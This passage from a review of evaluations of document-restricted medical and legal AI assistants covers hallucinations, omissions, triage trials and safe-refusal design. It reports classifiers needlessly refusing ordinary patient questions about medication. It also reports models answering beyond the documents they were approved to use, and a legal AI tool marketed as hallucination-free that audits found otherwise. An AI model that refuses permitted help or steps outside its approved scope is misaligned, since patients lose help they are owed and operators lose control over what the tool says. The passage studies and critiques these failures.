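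AutoMedica separately checked consistency by submitting 1,000 questions ten times each. The ten answers were close in meaning, with similarity scores of 94% and 97% on two automated measures. Such scores can stay high when a single number changes, so they are weak evidence that a dose stayed the same. The test also repeated each question in identical wording, but rephrasing a question could change the result. The later version answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria".

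### Correct answers from outside the documents

The MHRA held a workshop on hallucinations on 28 February 2025 with clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from industry. They discussed what they called faithfulness hallucinations, which are factually accurate answers that fall outside the system's intended scope because the model has used its general knowledge instead. An example would be the heart clinic's assistant giving a correct dose for a child.

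The participants called even a true answer a hallucination if it came from the general-purpose model's own knowledge. Their reason was that a manufacturer validates a medical device for a particular use, and that model is not itself regulated as a medical device. The evidence gathered about the device therefore doesn't cover answers from the model's own knowledge.

Reviewers find these answers hard to spot. A doctor grading an answer naturally compares it with what she knows, so she may accept a true answer that the documents don't support. To catch the problem, she would have to check every claim against the retrieved passages, including claims that look correct. The participants saw this as a gap in regulation and asked for guidance on "function creep", the spread of a tool into uses it was never approved for. The MHRA discussed the related question of intended purpose at a workshop in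 2026.

A count of major hallucinations tends to miss correct answers that aren't drawn from the supplied documents, because a correct answer seldom misleads a clinical decision. Reviewers in the later SmartGuideline test did look for such answers. Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, they classed 12 as faithfulness hallucinations, 7 as factual errors and 8 as citing the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one class. They found no hallucinations of any class in SmartGuideline's answers.

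Those 12 cases are poor evidence of how often a restricted tool goes beyond its documents, since GPT-4o was not working from SmartGuideline's documents. The pilot report also uses the term slightly differently, for information that is broadly correct but doesn't match the source material or cites a source that doesn't exist. Reviewers recorded factual errors in 7 of GPT-4o's 436 answers (1.6%), so under this definition the 5.3% in the table isn't the share that were medically wrong.

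### Omissions and the harm they can do

The workshop participants compared the tradeoff between hallucinations and omissions to that in a diagnostic test, where a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more disease. In the early test, SmartGuideline produced 7.5 fewer major hallucinations per 100 questions than GPT-4o but 10.5 more omissions, or 1.4 more omissions for each hallucination avoided. In the later test, it produced 5.3 fewer hallucinations and only about 0.5 more omissions, and the difference in omissions could be due to chance.

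MHRA attributes the early omissions to the missing drug data and to strict safety rules, which made the tool handle slight changes in wording poorly. Adding the missing documents or improving how the system rewrites questions can reduce omissions without loosening the rules meant to prevent hallucinations.

MHRA's two reports differ on how much omissions matter. According to the pilot report, omissions carried no clinical risk because the tool gave doctors nothing to act on. In the workshop report, participants argued that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as a hallucination, especially when the clinician doesn't know it is missing.

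An omission is more dangerous when the user cannot see it. A doctor who reads "insufficient information" can open the guideline, which takes her a few minutes. If the tool gives a dose but leaves out a warning about kidney disease, she has no reason to look further. AutoMedica counted only answers that were missing altogether, so neither the 35 omissions nor the 5 include partial answers like this one.

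A visible refusal can also harm a patient. The patient with ankles "like balloons" in the earlier example can't open a clinical guideline, and she might take "our leaflets don't cover this" to mean that her swelling isn't a sign of heart trouble.

The judgement about omissions affected the tools' risk scores. AutoMedica's case study rated likelihood and severity separately and multiplied the highest rating for each, which gave SmartGuideline a score of 2 and GPT-4o a score of 9. SmartGuideline received the lowest severity rating for hallucinations because it had produced none. But severity should describe how bad an event would be if it happened, and a wrong dose does the same damage whichever tool supplies it. If SmartGuideline's hallucinations had the lowest likelihood rating and GPT-4o's severity rating of 3, they alone would score 3, still far below GPT-4o's 9. SmartGuideline's low score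 also depends on rating every omission as harmless.

Some workshop participants wanted to sort uses of language models into three levels of risk, with "patient engagement" in the lowest, next to administrative work. This is hard to reconcile with another point from the workshop, that the risk depends on how well users can detect errors, because patients are usually worse at that than clinicians.

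### A heart-failure assistant for patients

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built by a team in Toronto, that closely resembles the invented heart clinic's assistant. It is meant for Medly, a programme through which heart-failure patients monitor their condition and can message nurses during working hours. The assistant would answer questions outside those hours, using only The Heart Hub, an educational website for patients and caregivers.

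The group sorted 109 questions into three classes. The assistant replies to the 66 "answerable" questions, such as which tests diagnose heart failure, with quotations from the website. For the 17 "helpful deferral" questions, such as those about diet and exercise, it puts advice to consult a professional before the quotations. It replies to the 26 "non-answerable" questions with a fixed message that it lacks enough information and that the user should consult a professional about any concerns.

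The non-answerable class includes both questions that the website doesn't cover and questions about diagnosis, treatment or emergencies, which the assistant shouldn't answer even if the website covers them. Both kinds get the same fixed message, which invites the user to try another question. That is the wrong response to someone describing an emergency, who needs to hear how urgent it is.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did the sorting, with five examples of each class in its prompt and instructions to be cautious:

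| Correct class | Sorted as answerable | Sorted as helpful deferral | Sorted as non-answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (66) | 43 | 15 | 8 |
| Helpful deferral (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Non-answerable (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 |

It correctly identified all 26 non-answerable questions, though by the same calculation as before, 26 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%. Of its 29 errors, 27 were on the cautious side. The most common error was adding an unnecessary warning to an answer, as it did for "What can I do if I notice an increase in my water weight?"

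The 12 needless refusals are more worrying. The classifier blocked questions about what to do about dizziness while taking ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two groups of drugs commonly used in heart failure, and about whether to take them with food. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it reacted to the mention of medication. They describe its caution as a safety feature, but an after-hours assistant is meant to help patients who feel dizzy at night. The classifier refused 14% of the questions that the assistant should have addressed, close to the 16% for GPT-4o in the vaccine filter test.

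The group also compared retrievers and how much of each page to give the model. MedCPT, a retriever trained on searches of the medical database PubMed, ranked the right web page in its top seven for 94% of answerable questions. The figure was 69% for keyword search and only 37% for BioBERT, a model also trained on biomedical text, so medical training alone doesn't make a good retriever. Giving the model whole pages worked better than giving it selected sentences. Its replies to answerable questions contained 75% of the words in the target answers with whole pages and 63% with selected sentences.

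A second classifier then checked whether each reply answered the question, and shortened it. The shorter replies matched the target answers more closely in length and wording, but contained 13% fewer of the target answers' words overall. Zhang and colleagues are sure that no important clinical detail was lost, because the classifier had to give reasons for accepting each reply. But no clinician checked this, and the drop in matching words doesn't support their confidence.

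This study isn't an expert audit, although its setup is close to the clinic's situation. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions from the website's pages and proposed their classes, which two of the researchers reviewed. The same model then sorted the questions. The study used text-overlap scores in place of medical judgement. Real patients would use abbreviations and everyday words, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their system handles poorly.

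### Accurate answers that mislead

In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that answers can be accurate and properly sourced and still mislead a patient. If so, even an assistant that only quotes vetted text, which seems about as safe as a restricted design can be, could mislead patients. A doctor considers why the patient is asking, while a retrieval system tends to find text that answers the literal question and leave out the surrounding context.

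Researchers tested Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity with 178 queries, using GPT-4o to label the responses and checking a sample by hand. The queries included 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial, each searched once by name alone and twice for its symptoms. Both systems mentioned the dispute every time they responded to the name alone. When the query asked for symptoms, which assumes the condition exists, only 56% of Google's responses and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the dispute.

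Queries about 28 medical procedures produced a similar effect. Asking why a procedure is safe led to largely different sources than asking why it is dangerous. Of the pages Google cited for either question, an average of 16% were cited for both. For Perplexity, the average was 31%. When the query asked about complications, 4% of Google's responses and 5% of Perplexity's gave figures on how often complications occur, while 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits.

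In one example, Google's response about double mastectomy after breast cancer included the statement that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The cited page supported this, but the response omitted the page's explanation that the operation offers no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer would still pass any check of whether a source supports a sentence.

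Both systems search the open web, so a vetted document set would avoid some of the problems Wong and colleagues describe. For example, they found responses that cited paid advertisements and an advocacy group's press release without identifying them as such, and a hospital would not index those sources. Vetting would not prevent lost context, because a system can drop a qualifying condition from a good leaflet as easily as from a bad web page. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in their prototype, where sentences taken from different parts of the website sometimes lost the links between them.

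Wong and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that search engines should send patients to trusted websites rather than generate text. They agree that ordinary search is better than the systems they tested, but point out that patients already use AI for health questions, often because the original pages are too hard to read. The second is that a system should return what the user asked for, because someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context is patronising and clutters the answer. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, including about their health, and that specialists can have separate tools.

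The second objection has some merit, because the study didn't ask any patients what they understood. The researchers wrote the queries to bring out the problem, and a response without figures is only potentially misleading. Still, the evidence shows that small changes in a question can determine whether a patient sees an important fact. The paper proposes adding the missing context, such as how rare a complication is, but doesn't discuss that a document-restricted assistant can stay within scope while doing so only if its documents contain that context. If they don't, the model has to leave the gap or fill it from its own knowledge.

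### Commercial legal research tools

The best-known audit in law dates from 2024, when companies were making strong promises about their AI research tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing the answers. They checked each answer and its citations by hand.

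The three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Thomson Reuters makes the other two. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% of the questions and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other tools, and Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more than the commercial tools, so retrieval helped, but by much less than the advertising implied.

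Differing definitions explain part of the gap between the promises and the results. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused or gave correct information without a citation. LexisNexis promised only that the linked documents existed. When somebody asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided, and the citation was still "hallucination-free" in the company's sense because the link worked.

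Their scheme handles the faithfulness problem better than a count of major errors does. When a tool answers correctly from the model's own knowledge, the answer counts as a hallucination if the tool attaches an unrelated case and as incomplete if it attaches nothing, so the tool gets no credit for being right either way.

The audit also required a passage to be good law for the jurisdiction and date in question, not only to support the answer. Lexis+ AI once answered that courts should judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had overruled. It cited a real decision that described the old standard and had not itself been overturned.

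Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a document-restricted assistant. It searched only guides written by Thomson Reuters's own legal editors, and the company claimed that its answers drew only on them. Its many incomplete answers are hard to judge because the audit didn't separate correct refusals, where the guides lacked the answer, from omissions. With a smaller collection, more of the refusals were probably correct. Yet despite its narrow collection and frequent refusals, it hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, which searched a far larger library.

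The vendors responded partly by changing their products and their wording. LexisNexis released a second version after the tests ended in April 2024 and said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters, which had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, granted access after the first results appeared, and Magesh and colleagues added the tool to their study in June 2024.

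These rates describe products from early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for today's versions. They also don't represent a typical lawyer's experience, since nearly half of the questions involved a false premise, a recent change or a difference between jurisdictions. The 2026 legal experiment with related passages showed that the underlying difficulty has outlasted those products.

The error rates of 0% for SmartGuideline and 17–33% for the legal tools don't show that retrieval works in medicine and fails in law, because the tests differed. In the early test, AutoMedica counted only errors that could affect a decision, while the legal audit counted any false statement or unsupported citation. AutoMedica also drew its questions from the guidance its tool searches. A national guideline usually gives one current recommendation, whereas case law may give several conflicting ones. AutoMedica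 was testing its own product, while the Stanford-led group was checking other people's claims.

### What medical evaluations leave untested

Most medical RAG studies couldn't have detected a faithfulness hallucination. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 healthcare studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 41 tested whether the retrieved text supported the answers, and only 12 checked whether the citations were correct. The other studies could report that an answer was right without establishing whether it came from the retrieved text.

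Only 47 of the 157 studies evaluated the retriever separately. In the other 110, the results couldn't show whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from a model that didn't use good passages. People judged the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the judges agreed with one another. Another language model did some of the judging in 41 studies, 15 of which described any measure against its biases.

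Safety received less attention than accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found a formal safety evaluation in 45 of the 157 studies. An earlier review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), found that only 24 of 251 studies addressed safety and 7 examined bias. The field may have improved between the two reviews, but the later one also searched specifically for studies that described an evaluation, which would raise the share that evaluated safety.

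The largest group of safety evaluations, 22 of the 45, relied mainly on people or a language model to rate how safe or harmful the answers were. Only 5 mainly tested harmful content, crises, misuse or deliberate attacks, so there is very little medical evidence on what happens when a user pressures a restricted assistant. Almost all the evidence also comes from stored questions. In 140 studies, nobody used the system in anything like a real workflow. Another 2 were prospective clinical studies, and 3 covered a system in actual use.

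Zhao and colleagues map nine areas of evaluation, and the handling of questions outside the documents isn't one of them. They include refusal only as one of several clinical safety measures, a group that was the main approach in 10 studies. They list weak abstention among the common failures in simulated cases but don't say how many studies tested it.

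## Trials and simulations of symptom checking

A leaflet can contain facts like how to store insulin. But when a person describes how she feels, for example by typing "my chest feels tight", no passage is enough on its own, because the right reply depends on things she hasn't mentioned, such as when the tightness started, whether it spreads to her arm and what other illnesses she has.

The retriever returns passages even when a question is outside the scope of its documents, and those passages limit which explanations the assistant can support. Chest tightness can come from the heart, the lungs, the stomach, a strained muscle or anxiety. A doctor considers the dangerous causes early, even when they are unlikely. An assistant restricted to leaflets on one condition can consider only the causes those leaflets mention. The user can't see this limit. She may know that the assistant covers diabetes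 but not whether diabetes is causing her symptom, which may be why she is asking.

### Chest pain and a set of diabetes leaflets

In an invented case, a hospital's diabetes service builds an assistant on its leaflets for adults with type 2 diabetes and instructs the model to answer only from them. At nine in the evening, a 58-year-old woman types, "I've gone sweaty and shaky and my chest feels tight. Is it my sugar?" She hasn't measured her blood glucose, and no leaflet mentions chest pain.

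The top passage, from the leaflet on low blood glucose, lists sweating and shaking as warning signs and advises eating something sugary and testing again after fifteen minutes. It would pass a similarity threshold because it contains two of her three symptoms and she asked about sugar. Many scope filters would probably accept the message too, since it looks like an ordinary question about diabetes. In the earlier paracetamol example, low scores were at least a sign that the leaflets didn't cover the question, but this message would produce no such sign.

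The model could answer from the passage and tell her to eat something sugary and wait fifteen minutes. Low blood glucose may well explain the sweating and shaking, but if she is having a heart attack, waiting delays her treatment.

The model could also abstain because the leaflets don't cover chest pain, and reply, "Our leaflets don't cover this. Please ask another question." This reply would count as a success in the missing-answer experiments, but the woman might decide that the tightness can't be serious and go to bed.

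The model could also use its own knowledge and tell her to call an ambulance. That is the most useful of these replies, but it breaks the hospital's rule, and nobody has tested how reliably the model gives it.

A safe refusal would still include emergency instructions: "I can't assess chest pain. Tightness with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack. Call 999 now." The hospital's clinicians would have to write this text, because the leaflets don't contain it.

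How well such a reply works depends on whether the system recognises the emergency and the person acts on the advice. The trials and simulations below are relevant to both. Most tested general assistants, and none tested one restricted to a fixed document set, so their results concern communication and triage and can't show how often a restricted assistant goes beyond its documents.

### Models alone and models with users

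*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

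The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions they based it on. Each did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The group also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. A response on conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from the doctors' list:

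| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

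Participants often gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

At least as much information was lost after the model replied. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users named one afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Part of the drop may be because participants named fewer conditions than the models did, averaging 1.33.

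Small differences in what people wrote could also change the advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario meant bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

Of the three models, Command R+ most resembles a RAG assistant because it searched the web before replying. Its users did no better than the others at choosing a level of care. This is weak evidence about retrieval itself, since the models differed in other ways and an open web search is very different from a vetted document set.

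The control group may be more informative for a hospital. Most of its members used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, most often that of the National Health Service (NHS). They read vetted text without a model in between. A possible reason they did better is that a web page on headaches can list warning signs the reader didn't think to ask about, whereas a chatbot may answer only what she typed. The trial wasn't designed to test this, and participants could combine sources. Still, their better results mean that a hospital should compare a leaflet assistant with the leaflets themselves before assuming that the assistant helps.

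Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. Performance on medical licensing exam questions did not predict people's results well either. A hospital that tests its assistant only with model-written patients or questions, as the Toronto heart-failure team did, could therefore miss problems that real patients would have.

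The participants weren't ill, and each received £2.25. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better when tested without users. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help real users, because the models in their trial already contained far more knowledge than reached the participants.

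### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The cases came from 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. The team also varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 16 variants of each case and 960 responses in total.

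Three physicians independently used published guidelines to assign each case one of four levels of urgency: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. They then resolved their disagreements. Half of the cases had a single right answer, and the other half had two acceptable ones.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 responses to cases that clearly needed the emergency department, or 51.6%. In all 33, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. After a reviewer raised concerns about the small sample, the team added four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues report these under-triage counts:

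| Emergency | With test results or examination findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and combining all six scenarios would lower the rate to about 17%. Neither rate comes from a representative sample of the emergencies people bring to a chatbot. A reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the results, so 64 responses provide much less evidence than 64 different patients would.

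The torn aorta is the closest case to that of the woman with the diabetes leaflets. It causes sudden, tearing chest pain, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 32 times. The woman's symptoms are less distinctive, so she may have more in common with the asthma patient. The model often treated that patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to send them straight to hospital.

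Restricting a model to documents could help with some of these errors. A good diabetes leaflet would state when suspected ketoacidosis needs emergency care, so a model that followed it wouldn't have to judge the urgency itself. A set of diabetes leaflets would not help with asthma, however. The prompt in the ChatGPT Health test set a similar limit by asking the model to use "only the information in this message", but the message contained only the patient's details, so the model still had to interpret them with its own medical knowledge.

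ChatGPT Health also often overestimated how urgent cases were. It recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home. The figure was 95.3% when these cases included only symptoms and history, which is all that most people could type.

### Reassurance from friends and missing crisis warnings

Reassurance from friends or family affected the advice only in cases with two acceptable levels of urgency. In those cases, the recommendation changed from its baseline in 13.3% of responses with reassurance and 3.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated that reassurance multiplied the odds of a change by 11.7.

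The paper's revised abstract says that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but this was a narrow majority, 21 of 40, and the 40 include 8 changes that occurred without any reassurance. Almost all the recommendations in these cases stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In urgent cases with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly lower with reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. A friend's reassurance can therefore change ChatGPT Health's advice in a borderline case, but this test doesn't show that it makes the chatbot miss clear emergencies.

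The team also wrote seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts to test a banner that links to a suicide and crisis helpline. The banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained no test results and never when the message included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a helpline.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared more often for patients who hadn't identified a method of suicide, but the evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses to active suicidal thoughts without a method and in 16 of 96 with one, and in each group all the banners came from a single scenario. The inconsistency itself is well supported and serious. It also resembles the results of She and colleagues, where adding harmless encyclopedia text changed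 the guardrails' verdicts. A hospital that relies on a similar banner should test it with the irrelevant details that patients tend to include.

OpenAI had already said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That statement doesn't address the findings, and triage isn't quite the same as diagnosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that OpenAI also described the product as able to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to what they tested.

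### How the answer format changes the count

In the test, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer objected that people don't use chatbots this way. The researchers replied that their clear, complete descriptions probably made the task easier than real use.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 published cases, without the added variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. They also had a model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each assigned every prose reply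 to one of the four levels, so both also scored their own replies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

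Format made little difference across all 60 cases but a large difference in the emergencies. Every prose reply that counted as under-triage was scored as recommending care within 24–48 hours, but many were more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. A four-level scale has no category for such conditional advice. Across all the cases, 60% of prose replies made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question.

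The physician who reviewed a sample of the replies considered two of these same-day recommendations safe and disagreed that the asthma case needed the emergency department. This is one physician's opinion against the agreement of three. The version of the case with test results gives some support to the three, because it includes a raised carbon dioxide level, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail.

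The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from scoring, because the models wrote a new reply for each format and may have given different advice. The effect was reversed in an earlier part of the same work, where three models gave the right letter for another asthma case at most 24% of the time but recommended emergency care every time in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that neither format measures what would happen in a conversation, where the patient could answer the model's questions. But the scores also don't capture the delay that conditional advice can cause. A woman with chest pain may wait longer than she should if she has to find a glucose meter before she knows whether to call for help.

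### Early and complete information

In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested how 21 general-purpose models handled 29 standard cases as information arrived. They published the results in *JAMA Network Open*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models received each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference.

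Mass General Brigham reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. Early on, when they had to give a differential diagnosis (a list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms), every model failed more than 80% of the questions.

The second figure depends heavily on how the study defined failure. According to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, the figure is the share of questions that a model didn't answer fully correctly, so a list that omits one expected condition counts as a failure, just like a list that is entirely wrong. The Oxford trial instead gave credit for a single relevant condition, and its models succeeded about 95% of the time. The two studies used different cases and models, but the scoring rules alone could explain much of the gap.

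The strict rule has some merit for symptom checking, because the missing condition might be the dangerous one. But it would also fail a list that left out something trivial, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often a model overlooked an emergency. Under both rules, the models acted as the doctor but received accurate case descriptions instead of questioning patients, so the study doesn't measure whether they could have obtained the same facts from someone typing at home.

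This matters for a restricted assistant because symptom checking usually happens at the early stage. The woman with chest tightness has no test results and has given the assistant one sentence, so more than 90% accuracy with complete information doesn't justify letting the assistant name a cause.

### Real patients at a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, a chatbot designed to take a medical history, did better with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. AMIE asked about symptoms, gave the patient a summary to correct, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. It also sent the clinician a transcript and summary.

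A physician watched every chat by video and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or the conversation could cause clinical harm. No physician had to stop a chat, but on three occasions they added something. One asked more questions to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

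No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for SmartGuideline. That rate would apply to patients like these, whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. It therefore tested AMIE with emergencies largely removed. Even so, two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, and nobody would have made them if the assistant had been unsupervised.

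Eight weeks later, physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their proposed care, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

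The study had no comparison group of patients who prepared for their appointments in another way, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's care. The comparison with clinicians can't show this either, because the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, so their own diagnoses weren't fully independent of it, and nobody showed AMIE's care plans to the patients. The researchers also switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 chats because the original had become slow. Google developed AMIE, and about two thirds of the paper's 48 authors list a Google affiliation.

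The study gives a small indication of how often patients take symptom checking out of scope. Of the 114 patients who started a chat, two wanted to discuss a topic the study had excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Staff had screened all 114 beforehand, but these two patients' records gave a different reason for the visit. A public leaflet assistant can't screen its users this way.

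The Oxford trial showed that people often leave out important details, which AMIE's questions can help bring out. A leaflet assistant could ask questions too, but its leaflets may not indicate which ones to ask. For example, doctors ask whether a headache came on suddenly because that can mean bleeding around the brain, but a diabetes leaflet would not normally mention this. Brodeur and colleagues built AMIE on Google's general Gemini models and let it use everything those models had learned in training. An operator who wants an assistant to ask equally good questions has to add the relevant guidance to the document set or let the model use what it learned in training.

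### What a safe refusal requires

For the woman with chest tightness, the hospital needs a separate emergency check that runs before the retriever and scope filter. If the scope filter ran first, it could accept her message as a diabetes question or reject it with a standard apology, and neither would get her to hospital. Adding a page of emergency advice to the leaflets wouldn't be enough, because the retriever might rank the passage on low blood glucose above it.

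The check has to cover more than the obvious signs. A list of phrases such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe" would catch some emergencies, but ChatGPT Health already handled the most recognisable ones well. It did badly with the asthma patient, who was getting worse despite repeated inhaler use but could still talk normally. Clinicians would need to include such patterns in the check, along with the everyday words patients use for them.

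The reply should lead with one action. In the Oxford trial, participants were poor at choosing among the conditions a chatbot suggested, so a list of possible causes could make them miss the advice to call an ambulance. Bean and colleagues didn't test shorter replies, but an instruction such as "Call 999 now" at least doesn't require the reader to choose. The "helpful deferral" in the Toronto heart-failure prototype, which advises the patient to consult a professional, would be too vague for someone who needs an ambulance.

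If the urgency depends on something the person can check, the reply should name a sign they can recognise without equipment and say what to do if they can't tell whether it is present. It should also say how soon to see a doctor, such as "today", because someone told only to see a doctor might book an appointment for next month. And it should make clear that a symptom's absence from the leaflets doesn't mean it is harmless.

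Sending everyone to the emergency department would prevent under-triage, but it would overload the hospital and teach users to ignore the warning. ChatGPT Health's record with mild cases suggests that a model given only symptoms may already tend towards over-triage. The hospital therefore needs separate fixed replies for at least an ambulance, same-day care and a routine appointment, and clinicians have to decide which signs lead to each. Choosing among these replies is triage, even though the leaflet assistant declines to name a cause.

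Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing with scripted conversations, in which the patient's answers are written in advance so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. That would show whether the assistant reaches the right reply. To find out whether the reply leads people to act appropriately, the hospital could give people without medical training a scenario like the woman's, let them type in their own words, and record what they say they would do next. Some scenarios should involve conditions that no leaflet covers.

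## Failures in deployed health assistants and the rules on intended purpose

Scripted tests cover only the failures their writers think of. Once an assistant is in use, security researchers, journalists, lawyers and the manufacturer can find others. One chatbot described below answered patients' questions from eight vetted documents, but anyone on the internet could access their conversations. Testing its answers would not have revealed this.

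### What reports from live systems can show

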